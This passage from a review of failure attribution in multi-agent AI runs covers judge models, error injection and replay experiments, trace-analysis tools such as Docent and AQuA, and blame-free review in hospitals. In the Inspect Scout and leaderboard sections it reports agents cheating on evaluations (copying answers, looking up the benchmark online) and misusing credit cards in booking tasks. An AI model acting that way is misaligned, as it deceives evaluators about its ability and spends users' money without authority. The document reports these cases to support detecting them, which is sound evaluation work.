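A judge's score also depends on whether the human label is right. A judge that always named the origins Wang and colleagues identified would match the label in 45 percent of the runs they compared, slightly below the best current judges. An accuracy of 50 percent could therefore mean that a judge is wrong half the time, or that it is usually right but uses a different definition of the failing step.

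A judge can match the human label without identifying what went wrong. For example, it can match the label on a run that ended in a harness crash without detecting the crash. When the log is too incomplete for reliable attribution, a match may come from a guess or from assumptions the judge shares with the annotators. Who&When has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on some of its labels.

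Every run in Who&When has a labelled step, so the benchmark can't test whether a judge recognises when no agent was at fault. A judge that always names a step isn't penalised for this, but in practice it could lead a developer to try to fix an agent when the real problem was an unavailable website.

Judges may be more reliable for counting failures across many runs than for diagnosing one. All three of Zhang and colleagues' schemes matched the human labels on which Magentic-One agent made decisive errors most often, although they rarely found the exact step. Such counts are useful if the judge's mistakes roughly cancel out. The mistakes would not cancel out in Chen and colleagues' Magentic-One runs, because a judge that misses most early errors will probably report too few planning faults by the orchestrator, no matter how many runs it reads.

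## Experiments that inject errors or replay runs

A judge model and the annotators who supply its labels both work from a finished trace. The trace shows that a later step used an earlier result, but readers have to guess what would have happened if the earlier step had been different. An experiment can test this by changing the step and running the agent again. Researchers either insert an error into a run that was succeeding or restart a failed run from an earlier point.

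Finding the failing step only by reading the run is risky because a step can look wrong without causing a failure. Shen and colleagues mixed 10 successful coding runs in with the failed runs they gave to judge models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each marked a "first mistake" in 8 of the 10 successful runs. Some of the marked steps may have been real mistakes that the agent later repaired.

### Injecting an error into a successful run

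*Who&When Pro* (2026) creates failures that start at a known step. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, injects an error, such as an invented fact or a wrong tool argument, and then lets the run continue. According to *ReCast*, the pipeline keeps only the injections that turn a success into a failure. The dataset has 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, covering text, images and video. Each run is labelled with the step and the kind of error, and multi-agent runs are also labelled with the agent that made the error. Labelling that many runs by hand would take about 5,500 hours at the pace of the Who&When experts.

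Suppose the agents in the film run had correctly answered six. An experimenter could replay the run up to step 15 and insert a comparison at step 16 that puts *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead of *Demon Slayer*. If the agents then answer five, the run is added to the collection with the label "Assistant, step 16". If a later agent catches the mistake, the run is left out, so the collection contains only errors that the agents failed to repair.

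Even here the cause isn't completely certain, because agents sometimes fail by chance. If an agent solves the film task in 60 percent of attempts, a harmless change at an early step would still be followed by failure 40 percent of the time. Rerunning the agent several times from the same point without the injected error would show how often it fails by chance.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects ten types of fault into the agents' surroundings across five systems, including corrupted tool output, long delays and messages sent to the wrong agent. Its 275 runs include fault-free runs on the same inputs, so a developer can directly compare runs with and without a fault. These faults resemble the harness and infrastructure problems that collections of agent errors tend to leave out.

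### AgenTracer

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used injection and replay to produce training data for a small judge model. For failed runs, a language model (DeepSeek-R1) reads the trace, the error messages and the correct answer. Starting at step 0, it proposes a small correction to each step in turn, without giving away the solution, and the agents redo the rest of the run. The first step whose correction leads to success is labelled as the failing step. For successful runs, the same model corrupts randomly chosen steps until the run fails. The two procedures produced over 2,000 labelled runs from six agent systems.

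The search through failed runs can stop too early because the published algorithm reruns each corrected step only once. In the film example, the agents succeed 60 percent of the time from any point before the misreading. A pointless correction at step 0 would be followed by success just as often, and step 0 would then be labeled as the failing step. The chance of the search passing all 16 steps before step 16 is less than one in a million (0.4¹⁶). The problem is smaller for tasks that the agents rarely solve, but at a 2 percent success rate the search would still stop too early in about 28 percent of runs (1 − 0.98¹⁶).

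Zhang, Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Half of the reward depends on naming the right agent and half on the step. The step half is scaled by exp(−d²/2) for an answer d steps from the labeled step, so this factor falls from 1 for an exact match to 0.61 one step away and 0.14 two steps away.

Without access to the correct answers, the trained model found the labelled step in 37.3 percent of the short Who&When runs and 20.7 percent of the long ones. Before training, it scored 5.6 and 3.5 percent, so training on imperfect labels can evidently still help a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, did about as well as the trained model, but methods from 2026 have since outperformed both.

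### Ten replays from each side of a suspect step

A developer who suspects step 16 of the film run can test it without writing a correction. The developer restores the run to the moment before step 16, so that the Assistant has the ranking table but has not yet compared the lists, and lets the agents finish ten times. The developer then does the same from the moment after step 16, with the misreading in place. Say the agents answer correctly 6 times out of 10 from before the step and once out of 10 from after it. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

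The success rate drops by 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, or 50 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 10) = 0.18.

With so few runs, an interval calculated from the Wilson intervals of the two rates is more reliable than one based on the standard error alone. It extends from 8 to 75 points. The step probably matters, but the developer can't yet say whether it accounts for most of the failure or only a small part. The table shows what more replays would add if the rates stayed the same and each replay cost $0.50:

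| Replays from each point | Successes before and after | 95 percent interval for the drop (points) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 and 1 | 8 to 75 | $10 |
| 40 | 24 and 4 | 30 to 65 | $40 |
| 160 | 96 and 16 | 40 to 58 | $160 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many replays. Small drops take many more replays to detect than large ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 60 to 10 percent, the developer needs about 14 replays from each point, compared with about 97 for a drop from 60 to 40 percent.

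Searching the whole run costs even more. Replaying the film run 40 times from before each of its 20 steps would take 800 replays, or $400. Testing many steps also produces false alarms, because at the usual 5 percent threshold, up to one in twenty harmless steps will seem to matter.

### What replay finds in real coding runs

To reduce the number of replays, Shen and colleagues first restart a coding agent eight times from every fifth step (every tenth later in the run). They then search between the points where success falls sharply, and increase the restarts to 32 per step on both sides of the largest drop. This still took an average of 331 restarts per failed run, including about 55 used only to test the judges' labels.

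In one run, the agent had to repair a plotting library. At step 6, it ran a search that led it to the wrong part of the code. Of 32 restarts from before that step, 9 succeeded, while none of the 32 from after it did. A reader could easily miss this step, because searching for a file isn't a visible error. Overall, 81 percent of the decisive steps only read something, and 6 percent edited the code. Reading was nearly as common at other steps, at 75 percent.

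Even this many restarts often can't identify one step. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure using the measured success rates, it found the exact step with the largest drop in the agent's chance of success in only 28 percent of attempts. In 30 of the 47 failed runs, that chance declined over several steps rather than in one large drop.

The measurements were more useful for deciding when to give up and start again. Starting over at the best measured point would raise the estimated success rate on the affected tasks from 44 to 57 percent, while starting over at a judge's label would lower it by 3 to 8 points. A test supported the first estimate, with 240 new runs succeeding 39 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 26 percent if the agent had continued.

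### Repairs and lucky reruns

Other methods change a suspect step and check whether the run then succeeds. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits a failed run into separate attempts, each beginning with a new plan, and has a model suggest an error in each. It then edits the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point and reruns the agents three times. The edited runs succeeded 17.6 percent of the time on Who&When tasks, 27.5 percent on easier GAIA questions and 49 percent on mathematics problems.

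A failed repair can also be evidence against a diagnosis, but only if the agents carry out the edit. In one case, the model's diagnosis was that the web surfer had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and the run still failed when the orchestrator told it to open the file again. Ma and colleagues count that diagnosis as refuted. In another case, the orchestrator told the web surfer to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent could only scroll one screen at a time, so the diagnosis went untested. More than half of the trials on Who&When tasks were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the edit.

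*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) adds a missing control, a placebo that measures how often the same runs would have succeeded without an edit. A model reads a failed run from a simulated retailer's back office and proposes one replacement action. The agent then continues from that step five times with the replacement and five times with its original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

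As a placebo test, Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and replayed the original action, and 27.7 percent of the runs succeeded. A method that chose steps at random could have claimed those successes as repairs. The rate varies between collections, and Canale and Soulis cite 6.90 percent for unguided reruns in *Repair or Resample?* (2026). It also depends on where in the run the replay starts. Replays from the first irreversible action succeeded only 3.5 percent of the time, partly because the study selected failures that rarely recovered from there. The higher rate from random steps is still surprising, and may mean that the restart itself changes how the agent behaves.

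Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring of 13 models, raised the success rate by 51.3 points more than the placebo did. No difference between the models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In one 44-step run, an agent compensated a customer for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. The models proposed several different repairs:

| Proposed repair | Successes after the repair | Successes after the placebo |
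|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email at step 43 (nine models) | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Look up a different order at step 34 (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last repair made matters worse. The first two appear to work even though they change different steps, so a successful repair doesn't show where the failure began.

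*CausalFlow* (2026) also changes single steps and reruns the steps after them, then looks for the smallest repair that works. It reports that many runs, in tasks from mathematics to medical browsing, need only a local repair.

### Early steps and shared blame

Replaying a run from a harmless early step tends to make that step look like the cause of the failure, because the agents also redo every later step and may avoid the real error this time. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) therefore chooses the latest step at which a new decision still significantly improves the outcome. In the film run, that is step 16 if replays that start after it almost never succeed.

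The step this rule chooses depends on the number of replays. If the agents still recover 6 percent of the time after step 16, ten replays will probably include no recoveries, but several hundred will include some. With several hundred replays, the rule would choose a later step, closer to the point of no return than to the error.

Shah also deals with failures that require two errors, such as when one agent misreads a table and a checker approves the result. In a synthetic test of this kind, each error recurs 30 percent of the time when the agent repeats the step. Repeating both steps lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3), a reduction of 0.91. Repeating only one step gives a reduction of 0.70. Adding the reductions from repeating each step alone gives 1.40, which counts some of the blame twice.

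The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each step's effect over the possible orders of repair. Repairing a step first reduces the failure rate by 0.70, and repairing it second reduces the rate by 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21. Each step's share is the average of these, 0.455, and the two shares add up to 0.91. Shah's program estimated the shares at 0.44 and 0.45. The tests used artificial cases with known answers, so they show that the calculation works but not how accurate it would be on long natural runs.

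### Comparing repeated runs of the same task

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) presents FAMAS, which adapts spectrum analysis, a software debugging technique for finding actions associated with failure across many runs. For example, if agents read two lists to compare them in most failed runs but use a script in most successful ones, the reading step is suspect. FAMAS found the labelled step in 54 of the 184 Who&When runs (29.35 percent) and took about 105 minutes per failure.

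This method doesn't require anyone to choose a suspect step or write a repair. But it only shows correlation, and a symptom can correlate with failure as strongly as the cause does. For example, an apology to the user might appear in every failed run and no successful one without having caused any of the failures.

### What limits replay

Some of the randomness comes from the model provider. Shah notes that hosted models can give different answers even at a temperature of zero, because the provider's computers process requests in varying groups and round numbers differently. Repeating the run handles this variation but takes more computation. Differences in the environment are harder to handle because the agent no longer starts from the same situation. Shen and colleagues ran their coding agents without network access and re-executed every recorded command, yet could exactly reconstruct only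 70 of 94 runs (74 percent). The other 24 printed values that changed each time.

Replaying a run is even harder when the agent used websites, because a page it opened at step 12 may have changed or disappeared by the time someone investigates. The harness can save each page and return the saved copy during a replay, but this works only while the agent repeats its original actions. After a correction, the agent may open a page that was never saved. The developer then has to use the live page, and if the run succeeds, the cause could be a change to the page rather than the correction.

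Irreversible actions are the most serious obstacle to replay, because rerunning a step that makes a payment or sends an email would do it again. Shah excludes real tools with side effects, and Canale and Soulis use a simulated company whose exact state they can restore. A team that wants to replay its own failures needs a copy of its systems that it can restore in the same way, and the results are less reliable where the copy differs from the real systems.

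Ordinary logs are rarely enough to replay a run. Ma and colleagues could not restart the published Who&When runs because the logs contain messages but not the state of the agents and browser, so they reran the tasks and collected new failures with saved checkpoints. A replay must also stay within the original step limit. In the main experiment by Shen and colleagues, 31 percent of the continuations failed because they ran out of steps, so if success drops late in a run, part of the drop may be due to having too few steps left.

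### Natural and injected failures

Judge models do much better on injected errors than on natural ones. Deng and colleagues tested the same methods, all using GLM-5.2, on the 184 Who&When runs and on 300 text runs from *Who&When Pro*. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | Exact step, natural | Exact step, injected | Within one step, natural | Within one step, injected | Category, injected |
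|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 17.9 | 69.7 | 46.7 | 80.0 | 28.0 |
| Step by step | 27.2 | 69.0 | 41.3 | 77.3 | 27.7 |
| Binary search | 31.5 | 64.3 | 44.6 | 74.0 | 25.0 |
| DeFA | 52.7 | 80.3 | 57.1 | 89.3 | 41.0 |

Cleaner labels probably explain part of the gap. The experimenter knows where the injected error is, whereas annotators of natural failures may choose the wrong step. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When labels and considered 14 uncertain. In 7 of those, they saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched 53 percent of the labels they trusted and 7 percent of the others. They had compared the labels with model answers before the review, which may have made them more likely to doubt labels the models had missed. The 53 percent is still well below the scores on injected errors, but the model and prompts were different.

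Injected errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The rest of the run came from a successful attempt, so one bad step can stand out, while a natural failure often contains several mistakes and a weak plan from the start. A model asked to write an error may also leave traces of its style. Researchers could test this by showing people single steps out of context and asking which ones look artificial.

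Some injected runs also have several accepted answers, and a judge gets full credit for matching any of them, whereas each natural run has a single label. Rescoring the same answers against one label per run would show how much this affects the scores.

Run length is another likely reason. Deng and colleagues treat 6 to 8 steps as an intermediate length for the injected runs, compared with 11 to 32 for Who&When. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3 percent of injected runs overall but in 67.6 percent of those with 6 to 8 steps, so runs shorter than 6 steps probably raise the overall figure. A fair comparison would match the two collections by length.

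Near misses account for some of the gap between natural and injected runs in whole-trace prompting. The gap shrinks from 52 to 33 points when an answer one step away counts as correct. DeFA's gap grows slightly under the same scoring, from 28 to 32 points.

A judge's score on injected errors is a poor predictor of how well it will do on a developer's own failures. A low score can still reveal a weak method, since a judge that misses obvious injected errors is unlikely to find subtle ones.

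### The right step with the wrong category

DeFA found the injected step in 80.3 percent of runs but correctly named the error's category in only 41.0 percent. It therefore found the right step but gave the wrong category in at least 39 percent of runs, and got both right in somewhere between 21 and 41 percent.

The task is harder than choosing among the four stages because the list has 17 categories in six groups: perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination. A judge that confuses a numerical error with another reasoning error has still found the right stage, but confusing a hallucination with inadequate verification would send the developer to the wrong part of the system. The overall score treats both mistakes the same way, so accuracy at identifying the stage could be well above 41 percent.

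The category labels are also less certain than the step labels. The experimenter chooses where the error goes, but a reader may reasonably categorize it differently. For example, a model asked to inject "context loss" into the film run might make the Assistant leave out *Demon Slayer*, which looks to a reader like a misread table. Similarly, annotators of natural failures agreed on the step more often than on the kind of error.

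Counting failures by stage with an unchecked judge is therefore risky. A developer can use the judge to find a candidate step, then have a person check what information the agent had and classify the fault.

An experiment could also help classify the fault. Shah's program can replace a tool's result, edit the history, force a particular action or continue with a different model. In the real film run, replacing the table at step 12 with a fresh, correct copy should leave the success rate unchanged, because the original table was complete. If a different model then reads the same table correctly nearly every time, the fault was probably in reasoning. If the copy does raise the success rate, the developer should examine how the browsing agent obtained the original.

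## Trace-analysis tools in use and the repairs they lead to

Shen and colleagues needed hundreds of restarts per failed run to locate a decisive step by experiment. Developers whose agents serve thousands of users can't do that for every failure. They can't read every trace either, because a single trace can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, as *Analyzing long agent transcripts* notes. Most of their tools therefore look for faults that recur across many runs, and a person decides which fault to repair.

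### Docent

Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, accepts any text trace from one agent or a team. According to Transluce's *Precisely understand complex AI behaviors*, developers can record runs with a Python library or upload logs from Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Docent can't use evidence that exists only in a picture. In the reimbursement run from Fine-MFA, it could find the agent's claim that the grade was A, but not the B in the screenshot.

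In Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a developer asks a question in ordinary language, such as why a model fails on a set of tasks, and a coding agent turns it into a short program called an analysis plan. The program has two kinds of step. Query steps select, group and count traces with database commands, so they give the same result each time. Reading steps send the selected items to a language model with an instruction. In one example, a query selects 100 traces, and a reading step calls a model once per trace to summarise the agent's mistakes in a sentence or two. A second query collects the summaries, and a final model call sorts them into 5 to 10 categories. That call receives only the summaries, so mistakes they leave out can't appear in any category.

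A developer can't tell what to change from a broad category such as "poor planning". Transluce's *Docent Agent* therefore suggests repeatedly sorting the failures within each category until they are specific enough to act on. It also suggests comparing failed runs with successful runs of the same task, and checking whether the fault explains the difference in scores.

Docent can point a developer to a specific place in a trace because its models cite the items behind each claim, but it doesn't test whether the cited mistake caused the failure. A model following the example instructions looks for "decisive" failure modes and judges which ones were decisive by reading, as the judge models do. The citations also go back only one stage, so the call that sorts the summaries can cite a summary but not the message behind it. The developer has to follow the plan back to the original trace to find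 that message.

Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents can misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that support a misleading story, and that the final output doesn't reveal these mistakes. Docent therefore displays every step of a plan and can require a person to approve the reading steps before they run. Users can turn the approval off, and two of Transluce's example instructions do so. In the documentation, Transluce also warns that a model asked to compare two traces is likely to report a difference even if there isn't a valid one. It recommends using such comparisons only to suggest hypotheses, which a developer can test by having the model measure each trace separately and then comparing the results. Users can add human labels to measure how well a judge performs, but the measured accuracy applies only to their own question and traces.

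One of Docent's first published results led directly to a repair. On InterCode, a set of tasks in which agents write and run code, Docent found that agents were calling software packages that were not installed. According to Transluce's *Introducing Docent*, installing the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6 to 78 percent and removed about 30 percent of its failures. Better instructions for the agent would have been the wrong repair because the fault was in the test environment.

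Microsoft's *Evaluation triage pattern* includes a rule that if at least 80 percent of failures come from the evaluation's own setup, developers should correct the evaluation before making further changes to the agent.

### Inspect Scout and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Evaluators also search traces to check whether a score reflects the agent's ability. An agent may have passed a test by copying the answer, or failed because a tool was broken. The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source framework for these searches. Its users write scanners, which automatically search traces for a particular behaviour or problem.

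*Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a paper on transcript analysis that CAISI wrote with the UK institute and other evaluators. The paper covers the whole process, from preparing the logs to designing, validating and revising a scanner. CAISI contributed lessons from using transcript analysis to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations.

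A scanner can report a step if its author asks for one. Finding the step is fairly easy for cheating, where the scanner can look for when an agent opened a file of answers. It is harder for a poor plan, which may look reasonable when the agent writes it. A scanner also has to be validated again for each new question, because one that reliably finds copied answers may be bad at finding ignored instructions.

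The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which researchers at Princeton University set up to compare agents on several test sets, also uses language models to inspect its logs. The inspection found that some agents searched for the benchmark on the website Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and some misused credit cards in flight-booking tasks. These findings describe patterns of behaviour but don't identify the decisive step of each failed run.

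Most failure reviews leave out runs that passed, so a developer who relies on them would miss an agent that gets the right result in an unacceptable way. In a demonstration of Docent, Transluce selected 200 successful software-repair runs and had GPT-5.5 check them for cheating.

### AQuA, from a user's session to a changed prompt

Production runs often have no correct answer to compare with, so a tool has to detect failures before it can explain them. *Detecting silent agent failures with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore optimization* describes an Amazon service that groups failures across hundreds of sessions, ranks the groups by the share of sessions affected, and gives one explanation for each group. Google's Agent Platform provides similar groups as a level of detail between overall statistics and individual traces, according to Google Cloud's *Analyze evaluation results and failure clusters*.

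According to the Amazon page, developers benefit from being able to act on an explanation without opening individual traces. This saves time if all the failures in a group have the same cause. But Wang and colleagues found that runs labeled "incorrect verification" had five kinds of origin, so a single explanation for such a group would be wrong for many of its runs.

Google's Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA) analyses an agent's production sessions, verifies that a failure pattern recurs, and then looks for the root cause in a snapshot of the agent's deployed source code. Developers then decide what to change. InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026) describes AQuA as a reference implementation, meaning an example that developers can adapt.

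In the published example, an agent skipped seat selection in 15 of 32 sessions and missed dietary preferences in 7. A trace can show that the agent completed a session without offering a choice of seat, but it may not show why. The prompt may never have required the choice, or the program may have let the agent continue without it. An investigator can distinguish between these explanations by reading the source code, but needs the version that was running during the session because the prompt may have changed since.

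After the investigation, the developers changed the prompts and replayed the 32 sessions. This time, the agent skipped seat selection in 2 of them and missed no dietary preferences.

AQuA's results are therefore recurring patterns and their suspected causes, not decisive steps. This works well for omissions, which are hard to assign to one step because the agent could have offered the seats at several points. A prompt that never mentions seats is a latent condition that affects every session until someone changes the prompt.

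### What a replay of 32 sessions can show

The drops are too large for chance variation between two equally representative sets of sessions to be a likely explanation. The table gives approximate 95 percent intervals, calculated from the Wilson intervals as if the sessions before and after the change were independent:

| Fault | Before | After | Drop in percentage points | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
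| Skipped seat selection | 15 of 32 | 2 of 32 | 41 | 19 to 58 |
| Missed dietary preference | 7 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 22 | 7 to 39 |

The intervals are so wide that even a result of 0 out of 32 is compatible with a fault that still occurs in up to about 11 percent of sessions. For an agent with 10,000 sessions a day, that could mean up to about 1,100 missed preferences a day.

A more serious problem is that the test has no comparison group. Suppose the agent skips seat selection at random in 10 percent of all its sessions, and the developers built their test set around 15 sessions with skips. If they replayed all 32 sessions in the set with the old prompt, they would expect only about 3 skips, almost as few as they saw with the new prompt. If the 32 sessions were instead a random sample, they would expect about 15 skips again, and most of the reduction would be due to the new prompt. Replaying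 the sessions several times with each prompt would show how much of the reduction the new prompt caused.

This control is necessary because agents are inconsistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Narayanan, 2026) measured consistency separately from success, along with robustness, predictability and safety. Across 15 models, it found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Repeating the test is therefore still necessary with a more capable model.

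Replaying a conversation, unlike replaying a calculation, can also require replies that were never recorded. If the new prompt makes the agent ask which seat the customer wants, the recording contains no answer, because nobody asked that in the original session. The developers have to simulate the reply, and a simulated customer may be more cooperative than a real one.

The same 32 sessions can't show whether the change works on new requests or has side effects. An agent that insists on a seat choice might annoy customers who don't care, or fail to finish when no seats are available. According to Microsoft's guidance, developers should look for patterns instead of fixing failures one by one when improvements in one area cause regressions in another. To detect such regressions, developers need to run new sessions and count all the important faults, not only the two they tried to repair.

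The replay supports the claim that the agent made these two omissions much less often in these sessions after the developers changed the prompts. It is weaker evidence that AQuA's diagnosis is correct, because a developer who noticed the missing seats could have added "always offer a choice of seats" without investigating the cause, and this might have worked just as well.

### Gains from AgenTracer's and DeFA's feedback

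Two research systems have been tested on whether their diagnoses help agents do better. The baselines matter as much as the gains:

| Source of the diagnosis | What used it | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | The agent teams MetaGPT and MaAS | The same systems off the shelf | 4.8 to 14.2 percent |
| DeFA | Trace2Skill, which writes instructions for future tasks | Trace2Skill with its own analysis of failed runs | 6 to 15 percentage points |

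Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained AgenTracer, a small judge model, on injected errors and replayed runs. Its feedback helped both systems, which suggests that a diagnosis can be useful even when the judge often misses the exact step. But some or all of the gain over an unaided system may come from useful general advice in the feedback, or from giving the agents another attempt, rather than from identifying the right step.

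Deng and colleagues tested DeFA within Trace2Skill, which turns lessons from earlier runs into a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent can use on later tasks. Trace2Skill looks for causes in failed runs and for useful patterns in successful ones. Deng and colleagues replaced only its analysis of failed runs with DeFA, so the test compares two ways of diagnosing failures. They used 100 spreadsheet tasks to improve the skill and another 100 to test it. They tested two models, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus, starting each once with a skill written by a person and once with a skill generated by a model.

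DeFA's version did better in all four cases, by 9 points on average. The largest gain was with Qwen3.5-Plus and a generated skill, where accuracy rose from 63 to 78 percent. With 100 test tasks, the confidence interval for that gain is roughly 2 to 27 points, assuming the two results are independent. The smallest gain, 6 points, could easily be due to chance on its own. The four gains together are more convincing, but they all come from the same kind of task, so they don't show that DeFA would help an agent that books flights or repairs software.

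This is still stronger evidence for a diagnosis than AQuA's replay, because the test tasks were new and the baseline also learned from failures. The comparison shows that a better analysis of failed runs can produce better instructions, but it doesn't isolate the value of finding the right step. Besides giving the step number, DeFA explains how the error arose and spread, and that explanation may account for most of the improvement.

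### Plain retries and general advice

AgentDebug restarts an agent from the suspected fault and gives it feedback about the error. The review *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* treats the resulting recoveries as proof that more precise attribution leads directly to better repairs. Recoveries alone can't establish this, because a restarted agent has another chance to succeed whatever the feedback contains.

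In the replay experiments, restarts without any repair succeeded about 7 percent of the time in one collection of runs and 28 percent in another. A repair method that succeeds on 30 percent of failed runs would therefore beat a plain restart by about 23 percentage points in the first collection but only about 2 in the second.

Canale and Soulis found that specific repairs can do much better than repetition. But in their delivery case, changes at two different steps both appeared to work, so the exact location may matter less than whether the proposed action is good. Restarting at the step a judge had labeled didn't help the coding agents that Shen and colleagues studied, but those agents got no explanation of the mistake, so the result is little evidence about the effect of feedback.

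A direct test would divide failed runs into four groups and give every agent a second attempt with the same step budget. The first group would get no feedback, the second a general instruction to check its work, the third an explanation that correctly identifies the failing step, and the fourth an equally detailed explanation that names a different, plausible step. Comparing the last two groups would show how much identifying the right step helps. If plain retries succeed 30 percent of the time and retries with feedback on the right step succeed 40 percent of the time, each group would need about 350 failed runs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

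According to the review, feedback with a vague diagnosis gives the agent too little to work with, while a very specific diagnosis may not carry over to related failures. In the film run, "check your answer" could lead the Assistant to count the same faulty list again. "*Demon Slayer* is in tenth place" would correct only this answer. "Compare long rankings with a script" could prevent similar mistakes in later tasks.

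Bad skills can stay in an agent's instructions, and the review warns that they introduce noise and contradictions that may reduce performance. For example, if a judge blames the web surfer for a run that the harness ended, a skill-writing system could add a rule about web searches that fixes nothing and slows down every later search. A developer can guard against this by testing each new rule on tasks the agent could already do and removing rules that don't help.

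### Cost, false alarms and missed failures

Reading runs with a model takes much less work than replaying them, but the number of model calls varies by method. On Who&When, DeFA made an average of 8.73 calls per run, and ErrorProbe, the next most accurate method with the same model, made 6.93. For 1,000 failed runs, DeFA would make about 8,730 calls and a Docent plan like the one described above would make 1,001, although Docent's calls may be longer or shorter. People working at the pace of the Who&When experts would need about 450 hours for the same number of runs.

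These methods work reasonably well together. A developer can use a pattern search on all the runs, apply a more expensive judge to several runs from each large group, and replay only the few runs that an important repair depends on. Reading several runs from a group also shows whether they failed for the same reason.

False alarms are likely when a judge's instruction assumes that the run contains a mistake. The judges that Shen and colleagues tested marked a first mistake even in most of the successful runs. A tool that summarises "any mistakes the agent made" can also fill its categories with false alarms. Adding unlabelled successful runs to the sample would show how often the judge reports the same fault in runs that succeeded.

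The review describes Wink, a system that classifies a coding agent's misbehaviour during a run and gives the agent guidance to correct its course. A false alarm in a report only wastes a developer's time, but one during a run may divert the agent from a correct approach.

Automated loops make independent checks more important. Google's *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* describes a coding agent that repeatedly evaluates and improves another agent until it reaches its quality targets. If the automated raters have a blind spot, repeated changes can raise the score without improving the service. Having people grade a separate set of sessions would reveal this.

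Companies seem to have become more cautious about relying on automated evaluations alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56 percent allowed some production changes on automated evaluation results without human review, or planned to within a year, down from 75 percent in July. Part of such a large drop in one month may come from differences between the two groups of respondents.

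Human reviewers usually look at the runs that a tool has flagged, so they find false alarms but not missed failures. Ranking failures by frequency also puts a fault that affects one session in a thousand near the bottom, even if it sends money to the wrong account. Hospitals that follow RCA2 rank events by risk for this reason, and developers can do the same with failure groups.

To estimate how many failures a tool missed, people have to read some of the sessions it did not flag. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends that domain experts regularly inspect a sample of traces, and that developers match users' complaints to the traces behind them. Suppose a tool flags 100 of 1,000 sessions, and reviewers read a random 50 of the other 900 without finding a failure. About 7 percent of those 900 sessions, or 64, could still be failures. If the reviewers read 200 without finding one,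 that upper limit would fall to about 17.

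## Blame-free review and what is held responsible

An automated tool can miss a failure, and an organisation can miss one too if the people who know about it keep quiet. Hospitals and software firms adopted blame-free review partly to get these people to speak up. Reviewers look for causes in the whole system and do not punish individuals for honest mistakes. The two main arguments for this are that people who fear punishment report fewer errors, and that blaming the last person to act hides the faults that led to the error.

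### Why punishment hides errors

The patient-safety expert Lucian Leape told the US Congress that hospitals' reporting systems captured only 2 to 3 percent of major errors (cited in Marx, 2001, *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*). He attributed this largely to people being punished for mistakes.

In one of Marx's cases, a new phlebotomist, whose job was to draw blood, had to label the tubes at the patient's bedside. The bright lights annoyed the patient, so the phlebotomist turned them off and labelled the tubes at the nurses' station. A nurse had left an unlabelled tube nearby, and the phlebotomist labelled it too, thinking it was hers. The hospital used that tube to match blood for the patient, who had a moderately severe reaction to the transfusion.

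Marx asks whether the phlebotomist would have told the same story if she had expected to be disciplined for breaking the rule. If she had said she followed the procedure, the hospital would have known that a tube was mislabeled, but not why. It would have had no reason to consider a remedy such as printing labels at the bedside.

Blame can also end an investigation too early. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx describes hospitals that respond to harm by going after the person "last to touch the patient". Firing the phlebotomist would not have helped the next phlebotomist, who would still have had to choose between breaking the rule and annoying a patient.

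### Evidence from hospitals

Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of drug errors, summarised in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, was an early test of the link between fear and reporting. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals by reading charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential reports. Edmondson also surveyed the staff about their teams. She expected better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more detected errors. Rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 detected errors per thousand patient days, and tended to be higher in units where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly (rank correlation 0.74).

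Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to talk about errors. Coaching correlated at 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, and at 0.31 with errors that investigators also found in the charts. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, ranked the units by openness, and the ranking closely matched the error rates in all but one unit. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse from one of the punitive units who felt treated like a badly behaved two-year-old.

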